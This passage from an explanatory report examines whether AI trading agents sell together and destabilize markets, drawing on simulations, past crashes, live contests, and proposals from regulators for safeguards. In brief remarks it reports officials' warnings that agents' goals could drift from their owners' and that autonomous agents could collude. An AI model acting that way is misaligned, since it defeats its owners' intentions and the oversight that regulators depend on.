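In 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, the exchange pause never started after the false report. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell with the price and the band moved down too. Requiring a second source prevented the reaction to the false report but had no effect on the selling that followed a price fall.

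The automatic freeze worked in all three cases. It blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, without waiting for the language model to respond. But it also gave false alarms in an hour with no shock, freezing the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times.

The loss limits worked because they stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. An ordinary stop-loss, which sells the shares at that point, made the market far less stable. With it, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, as each round of sales triggered the next. Morris and Shin's model describes the same chain of forced selling. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) examines synchronized selling among AI wealth managers.

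### Runs that need no price trend

AI agents can also coordinate on a harmful decision when there is no price to follow. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an article in the European Central Bank's research bulletin, simulates investors who decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Whatever investors do, the fund fails if its finances are weak enough and survives if they are strong enough. In between, it survives only if enough investors stay.

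Q-learning agents all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive everyone leaving. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect". Suppose withdrawing always pays $1, while staying pays $2 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of $1.80. If an agent gives its latest experience a weight of one half, a single failure lowers its estimate of staying from $1.80 to $0.90, which is less than the $1 from withdrawing. The agent then usually withdraws, so it rarely stays long enough to correct that estimate.

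The correlation formula misses this kind of shared bias. When every agent always withdraws, their decisions don't vary, yet the fund suffers the largest possible run.

Language models never withdrew from the fund when it was strong. When its strength was intermediate, identical agents with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so the number of withdrawals was hard to predict. Giving each agent its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made their beliefs and actions more alike, because the information gave them a reason to choose one expectation over another.

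The result depends on the game as well as the type of AI. In Fu, Xu and Ren's experiment, language models caused the bank to fail in most simulations, but those models could see its finances change from round to round.

### Agents rewarded for following the trend

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The agent they call a "herd-follower" earns a bonus for holding more than half its maximum position after prices have risen and less than half after they have fallen. Because this bonus directly rewards trend following, the experiment can't show that such agents become trend followers on their own, the way Banerjee and Szydlowski's program does.

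The herd-followers had frequent but short spells of large losses. But Aldridge and colleagues trained each type of agent separately, and the agents' orders did not affect prices, so the results describe the risk to the trader, not to the market. The results also come from one training run per setup, and the researchers judged the length of the spells by eye.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) uses a theoretical model to study the effect on the market. Trend followers' orders add a fixed amount to the next return after every rise and subtract it after every fall. In a comparison market, the same number of traders do the reverse. Traders within each group are perfectly correlated, and the two markets have the same volatility and trading volume.

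The two markets differ in how long price falls last. If the traders' effect on the return is as large as the typical effect of news, a fall is followed by another 84% of the time in the trend followers' market and 16% of the time in the other. The average run of falling prices therefore lasts 1/(1 − 0.84), or about 6.3 periods, in the trend followers' market and 1.2 periods in the other. Judged by a measure of similarity, the two groups would seem equally dangerous, although the trend followers prolong price falls and the other group cuts them short.

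A regulator can't distinguish them by volatility limits either, but can by the sequence of returns. If the traders' effect is a tenth as large as that of news, a regulator could use about 2,700 returns to tell which group dominates with at most a 5% chance of error. This assumes that the variability of news stays constant, which it doesn't in real markets.

Aldridge also lets profit-seeking agents choose whether to trade with the herd. The more of them join, the longer trends last and the more each earns from joining. In one example, when 15% of these agents started out trading with the herd, almost all of them eventually stopped. When 40% started out that way, almost all the agents joined, and the average run of falling prices grew from 2.6 to 3.6 periods.

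Dealers who earn a fee for taking the other side shorten these runs. But once enough money follows the herd, the dealers lose more on their trades than they earn in fees. They then leave all at once and return only after much of that money has gone. The model has no fundamental value to trade on, so it excludes value traders, who could profit from correcting the price. It therefore probably exaggerates how readily profit-seekers would join a herd in a market where people roughly agree on what an asset is worth.

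The cryptocurrency data show no sign of a dominant herd at the hourly scale. Returns from March 2024 to February 2026 had almost no correlation from one hour to the next. Large falls did cluster, but Aldridge attributes this to volatility clustering rather than to returns continuing in the same direction.

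## What live markets show

Laboratory markets can show how AI agents might trade, but agents affect real prices only if they control enough money. By late 2026, many financial firms used AI to advise human traders, but few let it place orders on its own.

### How much trading AI does

"AI trading" can mean an analyst using a chatbot to summarize a company's results, or a program buying shares without human approval. Only the program sends orders, although the chatbot may influence them.

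The most detailed recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). 196 firms took part, and 105 of them answered detailed questions about AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting human decisions | 80% |
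| Acting within preset rules | 46% |
| Acting alone, but with human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Starting and completing actions with little human involvement | 2% |
| Sensitive tasks such as executing trades, now or within a year | At most 9% |

These percentages count firms, not orders. Two percent of the sample is about two of 105 firms, and those two might trade heavily or not at all, since the sample also includes banks and insurers. The 46% figure covers firms that let agents do any kind of work within preset rules, so it is not the share that lets them trade. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding.

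According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, 2% of the AI uses that firms reported in the Bank's 2024 survey were fully autonomous. The other survey's 2% measures a different quantity, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same between the surveys.

Large trading firms appear cautious about autonomous AI. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the *Financial Times*. According to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), trading firms use more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, gave the same assessment in *Agents of change* (2026) but warned that the situation could change quickly.

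Older forms of AI are more common in trading. In 2025 the Bank of England reported that hedge funds and firms that trade with their own money use decision trees and neural networks to predict prices. These firms tend to keep a person involved and to build the models themselves, which makes identical models less likely, although models trained on the same price history could still learn similar rules.

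*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) reports that asset managers in the European Union mostly use AI to support human decisions. The few funds that advertise their use of AI have performed no better or worse than comparable funds and charge similar fees.

Less information is available about individual investors. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports a survey in which few people were willing to let an AI assistant trade their investments, though this doesn't show how many people already do. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) notes that some financial institutions also restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts.

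No official source records how many orders AI agents place for brokers' customers, or what share of trading on any major exchange comes from language models. Public cryptocurrency blockchains can show which address traded and when, but not whether a person, a simple program or a language model made the decision.

Counting only autonomous agents would also miss herding by people who follow the same AI advice, and a market with few AI traders could still depend heavily on that advice. If 10,000 investors ask the same chatbot about a falling share and then place sell orders themselves, all 10,000 orders count as human decisions.

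### August 2007: similar portfolios and borrowed money

Automated trading is much older than language models, and its past failures help show which mechanisms do damage. During the week of August 6, 2007, several large hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered unusually large losses, though the stock market as a whole did not crash.

In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy similar to those of quantitative funds, because they had no access to the funds' accounts. The simulated strategy does the opposite of trend following. Each day, it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better.

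| Date | $1 bought and $1 sold short per dollar of capital | $4 bought and $4 sold short per dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| August 8 | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| August 9 | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| August 10 | +5.9% | +23.7% |

A fund with the larger positions would have lost about 25% in three days. If it had kept all its positions through Friday, it would have lost only about 7% over the four days. A fund that had to sell on Thursday evening would have missed the recovery.

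In Khandani and Lo's explanation, one or more large funds closed their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. The funds sold shares they owned, which lowered the prices of shares that similar funds held. They also bought back shares they had sold short, which raised the prices of shares that similar funds had shorted. The similar funds lost money on both their holdings and their short positions and had to reduce them, which caused further losses.

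The two researchers presented this as a hypothesis, then tested it in a second paper, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007? Evidence from Factors and Transactions Data*. They simulated portfolios using five common ways of choosing shares, three based on cheap valuations and two on momentum in prices or earnings. The results suggested that funds had begun closing such positions in July. Transaction records also suggested that market makers temporarily withdrew money starting on August 8.

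Shared positions and borrowing therefore caused most of the losses, and thinner liquidity made them worse. Some of the funds probably followed momentum, but discouraging trend following would not have protected the others. A fund that owns the same shares as a forced seller can lose money this way even if it chose them with a completely different model.

### May 6, 2010: selling into a market without buyers

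The flash crash of 2010 was much faster. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
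| By 2:41 | High-frequency traders had built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41–2:44 | They sold about 2,000 contracts while the fund kept selling, and the price fell by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200 |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price began to recover |
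| 2:40–3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels |

The mutual fund company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If others traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth and volume doubled, the program would sell 1,800. The extra volume made the market look better able to absorb sales, although few buyers kept the contracts they bought.

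This was positive feedback through trading volume rather than the recent price change. By 2:45 p.m., the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the value of waiting buy orders in the E-mini had fallen from about $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

In *The Flash Crash*, Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun used the records of individual accounts and found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. These traders normally hold small positions for short periods, so they could not have absorbed a sale of this size. At 2:41, their net holding of 3,300 contracts was less than a tenth of what the program would sell by 2:45.

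High-frequency traders often traded in the direction of the price over a few seconds, a very short-term form of trend following. This trading probably deepened the fall, but the larger problem was a big seller that ignored price while buyers were leaving the market. As in the earlier example of dealers who leave before slower value traders arrive, other traders were willing to buy at lower prices but did not arrive soon enough. Borrowing was not a major cause.

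American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he did not intend to execute, including on that day. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

Flash crashes have so far done limited harm to the wider financial system. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that prices quickly returned to their previous levels and only a few institutions suffered. But AI could make slower parts of the financial system react at similar speeds.

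### Zillow's losses and its rivals

Zillow, an American property website, used computer models to help set offers for homes it planned to repair and resell. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. That November it announced it would close the home-buying business and recorded a $304 million loss on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for.

Zillow's rivals did not suffer similar losses at about the same time, as they should have if its failure had spread through the market. Opendoor, Zillow's largest competitor, bought about 15,000 homes in the same quarter, still made a gross profit and continued buying. Opendoor may have had better models and resold homes faster, but the size of the housing market also mattered. Americans bought about six million existing homes in 2021, or roughly 1.5 million a quarter, so Zillow's purchases were well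 under 1% of the total. Selling those homes could affect prices in some neighborhoods, but hardly the national price.

The rivals' large losses came a year later. Mortgage rates more than doubled during 2022, demand fell, and Opendoor lost $928 million in the third quarter. Redfin, another property company, closed its home-buying business that November. These firms had made similar bets that they could resell homes quickly before prices fell, and the same rise in interest rates hurt all of them. The rivals' losses look much more like the result of a common shock than contagion from Zillow.

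Zillow's experience shows that a model can fail badly without causing several companies to overpay together. But it is only a weak test of what would happen among trading programs, because homes sell slowly and each company used its own pricing system. If several companies had relied on one faulty model for a large share of purchases, they could have overpaid together.

### Correlated programs in a calm market

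Currency trading provides better evidence that similar programs need not destabilize prices. Alain Chaboud, Benjamin Chiquoine, Erik Hjalmarsson and Clara Vega studied it in *Rise of the Machines*, using records from an electronic trading system for 2003–2007. The records showed whether a person or a computer had placed each order. Computers took part in almost no trades at the start of the period, but in more than half of euro-dollar trades by the end.

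The researchers could not see individual strategies, so they inferred how similar the programs were from how often computers traded with each other. If computers place half of the buy orders and half of the sell orders, and orders are matched at random, a quarter of trades should be between two computers. If the programs tend to buy at the same time and sell at the same time, they will trade with each other less often. Computers traded with each other less than random matching would predict, so their strategies were probably correlated.

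Yet the researchers found no clear evidence that more algorithmic trading caused more volatility. Algorithmic trading also reduced brief inconsistencies between exchange rates. For example, if the euro–dollar and dollar–yen rates imply that a euro should cost 160 yen but traders can buy it for 159.9, programs can profit by buying euros until the gap closes. The programs make similar trades, but each trade pushes the price toward 160 yen.

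This result is a serious objection to judging risk by similarity alone. It fits the earlier simulations in which AI agents with an accurate estimate of value traded alike and improved prices. However, Chaboud and colleagues limited their conclusion to average conditions. A program can improve prices on 999 days and cause a crash on the thousandth, and an average over all 1,000 days would barely show the crash. The programs of 2003–2007 also followed rules their owners had chosen, whereas a language model may react unpredictably to a rumor.

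### Trend-following funds in recent sell-offs

Trend-following hedge funds trade futures on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. Their effect on recent crashes is hard to separate from that of other sellers, even though they seem the obvious place to look for the mechanism that agent-based models describe.

On August 5, 2024, Japan's Nikkei share index fell 12.4%, its largest one-day percentage fall since 1987. It rose about 10% the next day. The Bank of Japan had recently raised interest rates, and weak American employment figures had worried investors. Many funds had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy assets with higher returns, so a stronger yen made their debts more expensive to repay. *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), attributes much of the turbulence to investors reducing such debt-funded positions.

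Trend followers had reason to hold similar positions because the yen had been falling for months. CFTC records show that speculators had a net bet against the yen of more than 180,000 futures contracts in early July, but by mid-August were betting slightly on a rise. These records do not separate trend followers from other speculators, and they cover only a small part of the borrowing. At 12.5 million yen per contract, the 180,000 contracts were worth about 2.3 trillion yen, while the BIS bulletin roughly estimated the whole trade at 40 trillion.

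The sell-off of April 2025 also began with news. After the American government announced new tariffs on April 2, the S&P 500 fell by more than 10% in two trading days. On April 9 the government paused many of the tariffs and the index rose by 9.5%. Trend followers that had switched to betting on lower prices lost money in the rebound.

Funds that follow trends over months are unlikely to have caused the first two days' fall alone, but they may have added to it, as may other funds with rules for limiting risk. Suppose a fund keeps its typical daily gain or loss at $1 million. When share prices typically move by 1% a day, it can hold $100 million of shares. If typical moves rise to 3%, it must cut its holding to about $33 million. A value investor who uses the same risk rule has to sell just as much, even if the fall has made shares more attractive.

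Banks publish estimates of how much trend-following funds are buying or selling. Because the funds keep their positions secret, banks usually make these estimates by simulating standard trend rules. The estimates can be useful to traders, but they are poor evidence that trend following caused a market fall, because they assume that the funds behaved as the model predicts.

The Bank of England found that hedge funds amplified moves in British government bond yields when they cut positions funded with borrowed money after the Middle East conflict began in February 2026. The market kept functioning, and conditions deteriorated less than in the crises of 2020 and 2022. The Bank is also concerned that a small number of hedge funds use similar strategies that rely on heavy borrowing in several countries' bond markets. It warns that similar momentum positions could worsen a fall in the shares of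 AI-related companies, whether or not investors use AI to choose those positions.

### When ChatGPT stops working

Researchers can use outages to study how current AI affects trading without knowing who uses it. If ChatGPT stops working for an hour for reasons unrelated to the stock market, a change in trading during that hour may be due to traders who normally use it.

In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies with recent news. This is good evidence that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret news and traded less without it.

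Lower volume does not mean that those investors had been trading alike. If 1,000 of them stop trading during an outage, volume falls by the same amount whether all 1,000 would have bought or half would have bought and half sold, but their combined orders would have pushed up the price only in the first case. A test of herding would have to compare net orders, ideally including a day when the market was already falling. Outages are also an imperfect test because they are short and users can switch to another company's model.

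Large investors have an incentive to adopt these tools. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Jinfei Sheng, Zheng Sun, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang estimate that hedge funds using generative AI earned abnormal returns 2–4 percentage points a year higher than funds that did not. Part of the gap may exist because early adopters have better staff and data, although the researchers try to account for such differences. If the advantage is real, it could shrink as more funds act on the same information.

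### Language models with real money

Public contests show what AI agents do when they place orders themselves. In one contest, Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in October and November 2025. The models received the same kind of market data and instructions and could borrow to increase their positions.

| Model | Return after about 17 days |
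|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

Together, the six accounts lost about 28% of their money. Their individual returns varied, which can happen even when agents make very similar bets. If two agents buy bitcoin and its price falls by 4%, an agent with a position worth twice its capital loses 8% of that capital, while one with a position worth 15 times its capital loses 60%. To measure herding, a researcher would have to compare when the models bought and sold, and how much.

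The contest is also too small to rank the models. It covered one short period, so a few lucky or unlucky bets could decide the ranking. Newer models have since replaced all six. Accounts of $10,000 could not noticeably move the price of bitcoin, so the agents never had to deal with price changes caused by their own combined orders.

*LiveTradeBench*, by Haofei Yu, Fenghai Li and Jiaxuan You, tested 21 language models for 50 days on live prices of American shares and prediction-market contracts. Models that people rated highly in general conversation did not reliably earn more. The models developed different portfolio styles, which is some evidence that language models do not all trade alike. But portfolios that differ on ordinary days can still shrink together in a crisis, and because the orders were simulated, the test could not show whether there would have been buyers for the models' sales.

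Live tests avoid some weaknesses of tests on past prices. A model may have read about those prices during training, and a simulated trader can ignore fees. Only 47 of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined came with an explicit account of transaction costs. A strategy that gains 0.1% per trade before costs loses money if each trade costs 0.15%, so an agent that seems profitable in research might never attract enough money to affect the market.

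### What observation cannot settle

Regulators can often find out which firm placed an order. European rules also require firms to label the algorithm behind an investment decision in their transaction reports. The label identifies the firm's own program but not any language model the program may have used. Two firms with different labels could rely on the same model, and a firm could replace its model without changing the label.

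Firms may not know enough about their own AI systems to fill the gap. Only 24% of firms in the UK survey reported a thorough understanding of the AI systems they get from other companies, according to 凤凰网. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. A technical failure at one supplier could therefore disrupt many firms, but this concentration doesn't measure how similarly they trade, because firms can run very different models on the same supplier's computers.

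Even complete records of orders would leave a second problem. Suppose each trader's order is the sum of a response to public news and an independent personal component. If V is the variance of the news component and s² is the variance of the personal one, the correlation between two traders' orders is

V / (V + s²)

When both variances are 1, the correlation is 0.5. If a financial crisis raises V to 9, the correlation rises to 0.9, although neither trader has changed their rule or copied the other. Someone who saw only the orders could easily conclude that the traders had started to herd.

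Researchers can compare AI users with similar traders who saw the same news but did not use AI. This helps only if the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already trade faster, borrow more or follow trends more closely. An outage or a sudden model update gives a better comparison because it changes AI use for reasons unrelated to the firm's strategy, but it shows the effect only under that day's market conditions.

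The lack of a well-documented crash caused by language models is also only weak evidence that they are safe. Few are known to place large orders without human approval, so there has been little opportunity to observe what happens when many do. Business Quarter reports that in November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions limited.

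## Which safeguards reduce correlated selling

Order records rarely show why traders sold together, but in a simulation a researcher can apply one safeguard at a time and see which reduces the selling. Dividing AI traders among more models should help if they sell together because their models are similar, while staggering their risk rules should work better if the cause is that those rules are similar.

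*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) emphasizes similarity among agents. It warns that when many institutions rely on similar agents, trained on overlapping data and connected to the same infrastructure, decisions that make sense individually could destabilize the market. Saurabh Kohli, an independent researcher, tested both explanations in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (October 2026).

### A market of AI wealth managers

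In Kohli's simulated market, each client has an AI agent that manages a portfolio of cash and 20 American shares. Four things happen every trading day:

1. The agent forms a view of each share. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part is specific to the model's provider and part is specific to the client. Recent returns also affect it.
2. The client may talk to the agent, which then updates its target portfolio. These conversations are more likely after a large market move.
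3. An automatic risk check runs. Half the agents cut their shareholdings when volatility exceeds a target. Three in ten halve them when the client's portfolio is more than 15% below its peak.
4. The agent trades immediately, and the agents' combined orders move prices.

The underlying stock returns come from real data for 1990–2022, which Kohli reshuffled in blocks averaging 20 days to preserve realistic runs of bad days. The providers' market shares match worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. The agents' share of the market is hypothetical, since nobody knows the real figure.

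Kohli measured extreme selling by how far the agents' orders pushed the market down over five days, using the fall exceeded in only the worst 1% of cases. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. These falls were roughly one and a half to two times as large as with an older type of automated adviser that used the same views but reviewed each client once a month. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the risk.

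By the earlier formula, a large group of traders is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between them. In this market, the correlation between agents' views is

ρ = (1 − p) × [q + (1 − q)H]

Here p is the share of the variation in views that comes from the client's own circumstances, q is the correlation between different providers' models, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. With p = 0.4, q = 0.48 and H = 0.66, ρ is about 0.49, so millions of clients are equivalent to about 2.0 independent decision-makers. An unlimited number of equal-sized providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

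The figure of 2.0 depends heavily on the assumed value of p. It would be 1.5 with p = 0.2 and about 6 with p = 0.8.

### Varied rules worked better than more providers

The table shows how each safeguard changed extreme selling when agents managed 5% of the market, with 95% margins of error.

| Safeguard | Change in extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| More personal advice (p = 0.8) | +6% (±3) |
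| Large random errors added to each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Cap on the agents' combined trading | −35% (±4) |
| Varied risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| Spread orders, cap and varied rules together | −63% (±4) |

Giving agents different volatility limits can reduce how many sell at once. Suppose 100 agents all sell when volatility reaches 15%. A rise from 14% to 16% then makes all of them sell. If their limits range evenly from 10% to 20%, the same rise makes only 20 sell. But if volatility keeps rising to 20%, all 100 still sell, so varied limits help most when the shock is short or buyers arrive between the sales. The clients with the highest limits may also get the worst prices, because they sell last.

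The best safeguard depends on the rule agents follow. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the rules cut extreme selling by 65%, compared with 19% for spreading orders out. When every agent had a rule based on its client's losses, spreading orders out cut extreme selling by 34%, and varying the rules had no clear effect. Kohli explains that spreading orders out can't change the market volatility that every agent sees, but it softens the sudden sales that a loss rule triggers. Clients' loss limits were also already staggered because their portfolios differed.

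The cap takes effect when the agents' combined orders reach 20% of a day's normal trading, and then limits them to 10%. It was active on about 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two safeguards. A stricter version cut extreme selling by 59% but was active on more than half of all days, making it closer to a permanent restriction than an emergency measure.

The combined safeguards had no measurable cost for clients. They also cut extreme selling by 59–70% under 14 alternative assumptions, including different price impact and no trend extrapolation.

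### What the model assumes

Provider diversity fails largely because of how the agents form their views. An agent that favors one share usually buys it by selling another, so when agents agree, money moves between shares. Market-wide selling happens when agents move from shares into cash, and in this model the risk rules cause most of those moves. A real language model, however, might lower its rating of all 20 shares at once if given news of a coming recession.

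Kohli tested something similar by making some or all of the agents too pessimistic for five days.

| Agents affected | Largest fall caused by the error |
|---|---|
| A provider with 10% of clients | 0.19% |
| A provider with 40% of clients | 0.67% |
| A provider with 80% of clients | 1.05% |
| Every provider | About 1.2%, however clients were divided |

Provider diversity therefore limits the damage from a fault in one model but does little against a false story that misleads every model. Ross and colleagues also found that shared false commentary caused harm, though their market had only one asset, so agents with the same false view could not switch to another asset. In the crash-threshold study, mixing models also failed when all of them acted on a false report. When every provider was affected, the three safeguards that worked in Kohli's main test roughly halved the fall, from 1.22% to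 0.64%.

Kohli recommends model diversity to reduce crowding into individual shares, but the results support this only weakly. Among agents with strong views, more personal advice reduced the resulting price distortion by 15%. Using ten equal providers reduced it by only 5%, with a margin of error of 3 points.

The model is also a poor test of trend following because Kohli kept the effect of all views on portfolios small. Extreme selling was 2.00% when agents ignored recent returns and 1.79% when they extrapolated them three times as strongly as usual. The volatility rule partly substitutes for trend following, since volatility often rises when prices fall and the agents then sell.

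The model represents other investors only through its formula for price impact. It leaves out investors who buy when shares become cheap, who would make the falls smaller, and investors who sell ahead of the agents, who could make them larger. Market depth also affects the results. In one test where buyers withdrew more sharply under stress, one of three markets collapsed without the safeguards, but none did with them.

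### Replaying the crash of 2020

Kohli also added the agents to real market falls. The table shows the results when the agents managed 10% of the market. A positive number means a deeper fall.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Change with agents | Change with agents and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | +2.5 points | +0.7 points |
| 2008 | 67.8% | −1.5 points | −1.1 points |
| 2020 | 39.7% | +8.6 points | +2.5 points |
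| 2022 | 17.8% | −0.2 points | −0.2 points |

In 2020 the agents deepened the fall by 8.58 percentage points, to about 48%. In the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, they sold early and began buying again before the market reached its lowest point, so they did not deepen the fall.

The 2020 figure is probably too high as a forecast. The replay treats actual prices as if they included no automated selling, although volatility-targeting funds were already selling at the time. It also assumes that central banks and other investors would not have reacted to a deeper fall. The safeguards' benefit in that episode is also uncertain, because the remaining 2.5 points have a margin of error of 2.6.

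### Halts and limits with fast and slow traders

Kohli's simulated market includes a halt that prevents the agents from pushing prices down by more than 7% in one day, but they can continue selling the next day. Under much harsher assumptions, with agents managing 20% of the market, extreme selling reached 10.5% even with the halt. The simulation moves in daily steps, so it provides little evidence about crashes that last minutes.

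Sandrine Jacob Leal and Mauro Napoletano simulated a market with slow and fast traders in *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience* (2019). The slow traders act at regular intervals and switch between trend following and value trading, while the fast traders react to price changes and often cancel orders. Making fast traders leave their orders in place for a minimum time, or charging them for cancellations, reduced volatility and made flash crashes rarer. But the crashes that did occur lasted longer, because fast traders also help prices recover.

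The timing of a halt mattered even more. Halts that blocked trading before the price could make an extreme move eliminated flash crashes. Halts that began only after the move did not reduce volatility and made crashes last longer.

The earlier example with dealers who leave the market shows why the timing of a halt matters. Value traders check the price every ten steps, and between checks it drops from $100 to about $74. A halt triggered by a $5 fall would stop the drop at about $94.60 and give value traders time to arrive. If the halt began only at $74, the price would already have fallen, and value traders would have to wait for trading to resume before buying.

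A limit on orders can slow a recovery because it restricts buyers as well as sellers. Suppose a mistaken sale lowers a share's price from $100 to $90, and fast value traders close 30% of the remaining gap per step. The price is back within $1 of $100 after 7 steps. If a limit prevents them from moving the price by more than 50 cents a step, the recovery takes 19 steps. A limit that applied only to selling would avoid the delay, but it would also block sales that correct an overpriced share.

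Brewer, Cvitanić and Plott compared remedies in *Market Microstructure Design and Flash Crashes* (2013). Switching to an auction, which collects orders and fills them together at one price, restored liquidity and prices better than a simple halt or a minimum time that orders must stay open. They warned that intervention could slow the price's adjustment to a real change in the asset's value.

### When a halt brings selling forward

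Traders who expect a trading halt may sell early, while they still can. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed that this can make prices more volatile.

For example, suppose a fund must raise cash today. Selling now costs it $1 a share in price impact, while selling gradually costs 40 cents. If a trading halt prevents it from selling, it has to borrow at a cost of $3 a share. The fund should sell now if it thinks the chance of being unable to sell later is above about 23%. Several funds that reason this way could cause the price fall that triggers the halt. AI agents that plan ahead might also learn to sell early.

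China's experience in January 2016 seemed to confirm the danger. A rule there paused trading for 15 minutes if the main share index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On January 7, the index reached the 7% limit within minutes of the pause ending, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

Defenders of trading halts reply that this rule was badly designed, because its two limits were close together and the second one trapped sellers until the next day. In the United States, a 7% fall halts trading for 15 minutes, and the next limit is at 13%. The US market hit the first limit on four days in March 2020 and never reached the second. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although its members were reviewing their own system. Greenwald and Stein argued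 in 1991 that a pause can also bring in buyers who stay away when they can't tell what price they will pay.

This reply holds for traders who can wait 15 minutes. A fund that must meet a lender's demand for cash sooner than that still has reason to sell before the halt, so the objection is strongest where traders have borrowed heavily.

### What authorities have proposed

The Bank of England's warnings predate widespread agent trading. In April 2025, its Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress. That October, committee member Jonathan Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach,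 which the Bank disputed. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations focused on herding.

In June 2026, Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility if they responded in the same way to the same triggers, especially if their goals drifted from those their owners had set. She raised the possible remedies of making markets more resilient, building public policy goals into the agents' objectives, and installing circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across the market. She did not mention varying the agents' risk rules, which was one of the most effective safeguards in Kohli's tests.

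The Bank is also studying herding with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare them with rule-based agents, look for the causes of correlated behavior and test interventions. This could fill an important gap in Kohli's work, where the agents follow fixed rules instead of using language models to make decisions. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026.

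Hall sounded more worried by November 2026. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports him as saying that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee warned that AI agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments, leaving less time to respond, even if each agent worked as intended. The committee wants safeguards to increase as agents gain authority, Business Quarter reports. The Bank of England's November report adds that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. It also attributes part of a rise in French government bond yields to hedge funds reducing their borrowing. Using a variety of AI models would not remove this cause of forced sales.

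A 2025 report by Cecchetti and other scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, proposes broader measures. These include better circuit breakers, revised capital and liquidity requirements, labels that disclose the use of AI, and rules that make AI suppliers and users bear some of the risk. Capital and liquidity requirements would address losses from trading with borrowed money more directly than labels or model diversity.

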